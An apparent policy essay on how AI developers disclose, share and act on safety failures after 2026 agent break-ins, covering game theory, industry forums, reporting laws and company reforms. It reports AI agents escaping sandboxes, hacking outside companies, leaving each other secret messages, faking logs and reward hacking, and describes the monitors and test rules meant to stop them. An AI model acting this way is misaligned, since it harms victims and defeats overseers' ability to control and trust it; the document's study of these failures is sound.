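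The slower investigations agreed on more than the quick ones had. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that models had kept going when they should have stopped, often on tasks that were very hard or impossible. The benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. AISI suspected that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some of its agents broke rules even when they had what they needed to succeed. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

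This agreement is useful because two developers and a government institute reached it from different incidents. Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of its own and other companies' incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. However, a tendency that appears in both companies' models may come from training methods they share. If so, a third developer using the same methods would probably run into the same problem and add little to what the first two know.

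## What companies disclose about failures, by choice and by law

OpenAI announced a break-in after the victim had gone public, and that announcement led Anthropic to search its own records in July. Few failures have an outside victim who notices and goes public. When only the company knows about a failure, it can decide whether to tell anyone, and it often has more to lose than to gain from disclosure.

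### Who pays for a lesson

Suppose a developer finds that its agents delete records they cannot reconcile, and traces the behaviour to how it scored them in training. A useful warning would have to describe the scoring, which is a trade secret. Customers who lost records might sue. Journalists would name the company but not rivals whose agents do the same thing. If the warning explained how to trigger the behaviour, attackers could use it against every developer that hadn't fixed the problem. Rivals would learn from the warning without having to find the cause themselves, and might also gain some of the company's customers.

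Economists have studied a closely related problem where firms can observe each other's experiments. Suppose a thorough test of a new safety method costs $6 million, and the result is worth $10 million to each developer that learns it. Developers A and B decide separately whether to run the test, and both see the result if either does. The table shows their gains in millions of dollars, with A's gain first.

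| | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 4, 10 |
| A waits | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

A does better by waiting if B is going to test, and by testing if B is going to wait, since testing is then worth 4 and waiting is worth 0. Each would therefore prefer the other to test. When neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each tests with a probability of 40%. Waiting is then worth 4 on average, the same as testing, so neither has a reason to change. Both wait 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), in which case nobody learns anything. A single leader with the same costs would always test.

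Adding developers makes it more likely that nobody tests. With cost c, value V and n developers, the chance of this is (c/V)^(n/(n−1)). When c/V is 0.6, the chance rises from 36% with two developers to 53% with five, because each of the five developers tests only 12% of the time.

The result may also be worth less to each developer than the test costs. If the test costs 6 and the result is worth 4 to each developer, neither A nor B will run the test, although the result would be worth 8 to them together. A single leader serving both sets of customers would value the result at about 8 and run the test.

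Real companies make this choice repeatedly and with some knowledge of each other. In *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), the economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris model several players who repeatedly choose between an option with a known average return and one that can be judged only by trying it. The players see each other's results, so they free-ride and experiment less than would be best for the group. But a player may also try the unfamiliar option now in the hope that a good result will lead the others to try it and produce more information later. This partly offsets the free-riding.

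*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, by Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005), models options that yield nothing until a sudden success shows they are good. When players' strategies depend only on their current beliefs, every equilibrium again has too little experimentation. Players do better as a group when they take turns experimenting than when they all hold back at once. AI developers could presumably also gain by agreeing who runs which expensive test.

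The theory fits some kinds of safety learning better than others. Many failures happen in ordinary use, whether the developer wants them or not. Sales also give companies a strong private reason to release new capabilities first. So the models predict a shortage of costly safety tests but not of risky releases.

They also assume that everyone sees the results, but companies can hide theirs. If A and B both keep quiet, neither can free-ride, but each has to run the test itself, and they gain 4 each, or 8 in total. If one tests and tells the other, the total is 14, because only one of them has to run the test.

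### Reasons to disclose anyway

A company that expects to need its rivals' warnings has a reason to share its own. This exchange works best when the same few companies deal with each other for years and can tell who is holding back. Withheld failures are hard to detect, though, because a company that reports nothing may have found nothing.

Fear of being found out is probably a stronger incentive to disclose. If disclosing a failure does a company 6 units of harm and being caught hiding it does 20, the company is better off disclosing whenever its chance of being caught is above 30%. For OpenAI in July, that chance was close to 100%. Having more developers should raise the chance, particularly if they share suppliers who talk to all of them. But Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular knew of its break-ins, so even a well-informed supplier may not be enough to prompt disclosure.

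A company that reports its failures early can look careful to regulators and to researchers it wants to hire, but customers may conclude that its models fail more often than those of companies that report nothing.

Developers also share the consequences of an accident, since one company's disaster could bring new rules or lost customers for all. If five equal developers would each bear a fifth of that loss, each has only a fifth as much reason to prevent it as a single leader, which would bear all of it.

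Shared blame gives companies a reason to press each other for details. After OpenAI's first announcement, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was by then chief scientist at the rival start-up Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). He wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking, or whether its goals had drifted as it passed work to other agents. An executive at Replit, which makes coding software, said the whole industry needed to prepare for more such events, but neither of them could make OpenAI answer sooner.

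### What developers tell each other

The value of extra developers depends heavily on how many of their lessons reach rivals. Suppose five developers produce equally many lessons, and each receives a share s of every rival's lessons. Each then learns 1 + 4s times as much as it would alone, which is 1.4 times as much if s is 10% and 3 times as much if s is 50%. A single leader with as much use and variety as all five combined would learn 5 times as much.

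Nobody seems to have measured s. The main private channel for sharing safety information is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its six member firms in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its director told Congress (Meserole 2026). All its members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. The sharing is voluntary, and the Forum spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what the sharing would cover, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

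As Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes it, the agreement covers these kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission
- capabilities of concern, which could do large-scale harm

Capabilities of concern include help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and models acting autonomously. A report that an agent had hacked a real company would probably count as reporting one of these. A report on the cause might not, if the cause was a carelessly designed reward in training or a supplier's open internet connection.

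The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't state how many lessons members have shared or what any company changed as a result. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in its index that it was unclear how companies use the information-sharing agreement.

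Jailbreaks are among the easiest failures to share information about, because outsiders usually cause them, every developer suffers from them, and a warning reveals little about how a company trains its models. Companies have much more to lose by admitting their own mistakes. All four developers that had break-ins in 2026 belonged to the Forum, but the warnings that are known to have worked came through a public announcement and a shared supplier. Members may also have shared warnings through the Forum without saying so.

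In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections that would encourage companies to share information. It also saw value in involving other fields, especially cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged information about attackers for much longer.

Some developers have begun to disclose more voluntarily. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Failures of this kind are the easiest for a company to keep private.

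When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders can examine. OpenAI had detected odd activity in May, but it let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face break-in only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Rivals could learn from the researchers' account what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had failed to act on its warnings. OpenAI later explained part of the reason in its own report.

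### What they publish

AI developers now disclose less publicly by at least one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models' data, training and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The compilers changed many of the questions and added companies in 2025, so some of the fall reflects a harder test.

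The Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored in the middle. The compilers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little reason to aim for the top. If that is right, rankings may prevent the worst secrecy without producing much detailed disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on a range of safety practices, including disclosure. No company scored above a C+ in either 2025 edition. Anthropic received that grade both times, and OpenAI received it in December. xAI received a D in both editions and had a failing grade by summer 2026. These grades don't measure how much companies share, because a company can have good internal practices and still tell rivals little.

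Companies also hold back finished research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI, and had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them under its disclosure policy. If the report is right, DeepMind's researchers inspected a rival's product, which is one way competition is supposed to produce safety learning, but their managers kept the result from the public.

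Delaney, Guest and Williams (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on how several AI systems might fail together, on designing systems to be safe from the start, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave for study. They did not expect companies' incentives in these areas to improve much. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, so that forecast was too pessimistic for at least one company.

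Companies have good reasons not to publish some work. An exact account of how a developer blocks requests for help with weapons would help people get around those safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) describes its members' preliminary scheme for biological risks, from March 2025, which separates test results that the public should see from those that only trusted experts should see and those that companies should keep private. A similar scheme could work for failures. Developers could tell everyone that a break-in had happened but share the method only with other developers.

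### A standards body run by the developers

Three companies now plan an organisation that could set rules for such sharing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be based on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

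Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight of their planned AI safety group. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that an executive order for a government-backed version had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without federal oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

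According to 李's Chinese account of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, certify auditors, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and set norms for reporting safety and security incidents. The working group was still discussing who should run the body, and whether it should test models itself or leave that to a US government centre that already does some testing.

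The reporting norms matter most for safety learning. A company's silence can mean either good behaviour or concealment, and common rules on what to report would help distinguish the two. But as of late September, nobody had said how the body would enforce its rules. A company could presumably still hide an embarrassing failure, unless the penalty for being caught would hurt it more than reporting the failure.

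Limited membership is another weakness. The organisers did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta, which had also had a break-in, or many open-weight developers, though later rounds might include them if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry worried that the standards would become a barrier to entry, and the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the big American laboratories of using safety as a pretext to form a cartel.

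### Whether competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a rival about a fault is very different from agreeing with that rival to delay a product, but people often conflated the two in the public debate of autumn 2026.

Most of that argument was about slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. Within days, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging",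 in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI also face a lawsuit accusing them of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, Scripps News reported on 21 September in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even a weak case may make company lawyers more nervous about meetings between rivals, including those about break-ins.

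Opinions differ on how much antitrust law restricts the sharing of safety lessons. OpenAI's policy chief said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to work together on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work under existing rules than the debate suggests. But an essay in Just Security argues that antitrust fears have limited work on the models' own risks and kept the companies from acting together when Chinese developers copy their models' abilities. It concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also be responsible.

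Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help, perhaps through letters in which an agency reviews a particular plan in advance. Such agreements are a harder case than sharing incident reports, so the panel's answers suggest that sharing ordinary incident reports needs no exemption either.

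One panellist pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify rules against competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In a case closer to AI, the Justice Department sued carmakers in 1969 over an arrangement to share patents on pollution controls. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing the equipment, so that no company had to hurry. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. AI developers that pool their safety work too thoroughly could also lose a reason to do better than each other.

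The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill in Congress from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would protect only the sharing of risk information. The risks it covers include theft or copying of models by hostile countries, help with weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Google endorsed the bill (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). One supporter argued that companies with legal protection would lose their excuse for not sharing (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). That seems the best reason to pass it, even if the excuse was weak to begin with. In September, sponsors had reportedly added it to an annual defence bill, but Claims Journal reported slim odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year.

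### What the law makes them report

The main reporting rules come from California, New York and the European Union. Their deadlines differ more than their effect on other developers.

| Rules | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and some dangerous deception by models | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
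| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Whatever the office includes in yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, and serious security breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing routinely |

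The break-ins tested California's law more publicly than any other. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

SB 53's threshold is high partly because lawmakers raised it. They narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under those categories, an agent's loss of control counts only if it injures someone. The law's provision on deception seems to fit the Hugging Face case better, since OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. But the provision excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and requires evidence of a materially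 greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local notes that the law did not cover the other break-ins either.

The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. California's attorney general can impose a penalty on that scale for breaking the law, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A very embarrassing report might do a company much more commercial harm than that, so companies would still have a motive to read the definition narrowly. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

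Employees may do more than the fines to make concealment difficult, since only an insider might know about a near miss with no obvious victim. California law protects workers who report in good faith that a large developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law.

California also requires developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential. The 15-day limit starts when a developer discovers an incident. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, and the developer may report to another authority such as the police. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it would not have made Anthropic discover a January break-in any sooner than August.

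New York's 72-hour deadline is among the shortest in the reporting rules compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A quick report helps a state respond to an emergency, but it helps other developers only if the office that receives it passes on useful information. Yearly reports are slow in a field where most customers use models less than two months old.

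In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives the deadlines:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

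Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A regulator could therefore know about a fault for months while other developers kept making the same mistake.

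Kara recommends that governments do the following:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
3. Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, meaning some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
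7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Reporting rules that covered testing and internal use would probably make the most immediate difference, because most of the break-ins happened there. Including near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts as incidents, would add many more cases. But developers would need a fairly precise rule for what to report, because models do things in tests every day that could be harmful elsewhere, and a regulator that received reports of them all might miss the important ones.

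A safe harbour would give companies more incentive to disclose failures by reducing their legal risk, but it would not protect them from bad publicity or the loss of trade secrets. Of Kara's proposals, only sharing lessons across the industry would raise s by itself, though rivals would get better lessons if investigators were independent and the records had been preserved.

A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California and New York, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The post's author worried that a court might strike down the duties the bill imposes but leave its ban on state rules in place. A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would set up a voluntary reporting system, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A voluntary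 system would collect reports of failures that companies are already willing to discuss, and perhaps some others if it kept the companies' names confidential.

At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which countries would share information about AI incidents, AsiaOne reported. The pilot would be modelled on aviation, and interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and exchange information securely. Wong wanted to include what governments and businesses learn from using the models, since they see failures and near misses that may not trigger any existing duty to report. Most public knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, so reports from users would be a useful check on the developers. Wong wanted to find out what worked in the pilot before building anything larger.

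## Whether companies and governments act on warnings

Reporting a failure helps only if somebody then does something differently. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced long lists of reforms, and governments announced a few measures. Outsiders can confirm only some of these changes, and some had begun before the break-ins, so they can't count as responses.

### What OpenAI changed

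OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. One team saw them misusing the internet in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were leaving each other messages. Those on call advised that the test did not need to stop, as OpenAI admitted in its technical report of 26 August. The outage in early July was another sign.

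OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in a blog post the same day. "Should have" is the better wording, because staff on call in June knew the agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. That is plausible, since the people who responded to the July outage treated it as a security problem.

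After the break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors must now watch all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

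The reforms are expensive. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, so a rival that skipped it would save money. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the break-in had probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The technical report lists most of the reforms under "Changes made", but OpenAI had not finished all of them. It already required risky code to run in isolated virtual machines and had extended its monitoring. It was still developing a tool to shut down all tests of a given kind at once and writing rules for which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate. The escalation rules address the mistake of 27 June most directly.

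Outsiders can see a delayed release more easily than a new internal rule. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes this as possibly the first such delay by a frontier developer over hacking concerns. But Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI held it back because it might be too good at hacking, which would be a reason for caution even if no model had ever misbehaved.

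OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the September delay instead to an internal model that had got round its safeguards to reach the internet. The August reforms were supposed to prevent that, but Lotz does not say when it happened, so it may have been before them.

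OpenAI then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The model was much better at completing tasks, and OpenAI said it had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, ABC News reported. Less than two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of the public rankings, so the delay set OpenAI's product line back by weeks at most.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and had restarted them by 31 August. It had previously relied largely on correct network settings to keep models off the internet during tests. It added a classifier that automatically blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some remained on hold at the end of August.

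Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Most of the rules address a particular failure from the summer.

| Rule for testers | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, checked before every evaluation | Tests built by Irregular had an open connection |
| State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts | Models told that they had no internet access treated real systems as simulated |
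| Confirm that the task can be solved | Agents facing impossible tasks went looking for other ways |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision | OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test |
| Monitor runs live and end any that go out of bounds | Break-ins went unnoticed for months |

These rules are easier to check than most reforms, because people outside Anthropic have to follow them. They could also spread to other developers through shared suppliers. A firm like Irregular, which had four frontier developers as customers, would have little reason to build safe tests for only one of them.

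The most widely repeated reform, Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers to security, is a poor example of a company acting on a warning. Anthropic says it began the effort in early April, when it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and that most teams had met their targets by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless presented the transfer as part of the company's response. The effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the break-ins happened.

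ITPro also reported that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Whatever Anthropic's reason, the institute got less access to this version after producing some of the strongest evidence of serious problems with Mythos 5.

### Changes prompted by a rival's failure

Anthropic's models had reached the internet through connections that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had broken out of a test that was meant to be sealed. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure made clear it should strengthen the sandbox itself, the walled-off computer in which a model works. Anthropic moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out. This is the clearest case of one developer changing a practice because of another's failure. Anthropic's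 own incidents would have given it much less reason to make these changes.

Anthropic also used OpenAI's account in an experiment. It trained a model on 80 real training environments where earlier models had cheated or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. It then tested the model in simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute's incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details, without which it could not have copied the situation closely enough to test the idea.

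Rivals also influence each other through hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, but events at OpenAI are consistent with it. OpenAI announced its August pause soon after several senior safety staff had left, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave without the pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Under a single leader, a researcher who disliked the company's safety practices could resign but would have no other frontier developer to join.

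### Cheating, from a boat race to a break-in

Some failures recur even though every developer knows about them. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, is the best documented. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but scored more points by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the course.

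The same fault appeared in language models once developers began training them to write software. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to cheat. In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks and under 1% of runs on a broader set of tasks.

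Anthropic responded by building better tools, moving from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment by 2026. In February it saw Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

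Even so, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or openings for cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

At OpenAI, meanwhile, elaborate cheating was becoming more common during a training run that helped produce the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The break-in was also an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but carried on for days, because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method.

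No single rate tracks the fault from 2016 to 2026, because each group of researchers uses its own tasks. The closest to a current figure comes from Anthropic's simulated replay of the Mythos 5 break-in, a task that could not be completed without breaking the rules. Two newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, but still about 30% of the time.

This history partly supports the sceptics. Ten years of warnings did not remove the fault, and two leading developers had serious trouble with it within months of each other. But they had not ignored it. Anthropic's safeguards improved each year, but the models' opportunities to cheat grew faster, partly because the company was adding training environments so quickly. Another developer with the same problem would have taught either of them little, and a slower schedule would have helped more.

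### What governments did

State officials made the first formal demands in the United States. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to release more details of the break-in, and on 24 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena (CyberScoop). OpenAI published its technical report two days later, but it had promised the report the week before, so the subpoena probably didn't prompt it. Other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents (Axios). That request could matter more in the long run, because investigators could compare the documents with OpenAI's account.

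On 4 September the lawmakers behind three of the strongest state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe (New York State Assembly (2026)). They urged developers to agree on a framework immediately. It is striking that lawmakers who had already passed AI safety laws were asking companies to restrain themselves.

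The federal government had become more involved before the break-ins. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, which pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). By August developers were going through a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published. The demonstration of Mythos's abilities had influenced the government at least as much as the later failures did.

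In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. He cites a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged developers to accept closer outside evaluation. But Trump told reporters in the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 30 November, Lotz still described US states as leading on AI regulation, while the federal government debated whether to override them.

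Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a date that lawmakers fixed in 2024. The break-ins gave it a case to pursue with powers it already had. Canada's government was reviewing the attempts to hack one of its websites, and OpenAI had briefed Canadian officials.

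### The call for a slower pace

Anthropic's support for a coordinated slowdown also predates the break-ins. In February the company withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated, verifiable mechanism for pausing, in case AI began improving itself faster than society could manage the risks (The Irish Times, 2026). Felstead (2026) argued in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might forbid such a mechanism.

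After the break-ins, far more people took up the idea. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

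The two leading developers nevertheless differed in August on whether to pause. Anthropic said on the 14th that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later.

On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, named competition, profit and Trump's opposition as the main obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI did postpone its stock market listing until at least 2027 while it worked on safety. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported talks about a joint safety body, which became the planned standards authority. Nine days after the endorsements, Scripps News reported the antitrust lawsuit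 over them.

Competition makes this lesson hard to act on. A single leader could slow down without anyone else's agreement, but a developer with competitors loses ground if it slows down alone. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even though each might prefer a general slowdown to a race. More developers make agreement harder. If each is 90% likely to keep a promise to slow down, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 81% with two developers, 73% with three and 53% with six. In practice they would not decide independently, because one company that broke the promise would give the rest an excuse to break it too.

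Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and the hotline was a small start on the third step, but no agreement required any developer to slow down.

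Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the public frontier in early December. Rivals can't easily see when a company starts pre-training, so they would have to take Anthropic's word for the delay unless an embedded evaluator confirmed it.

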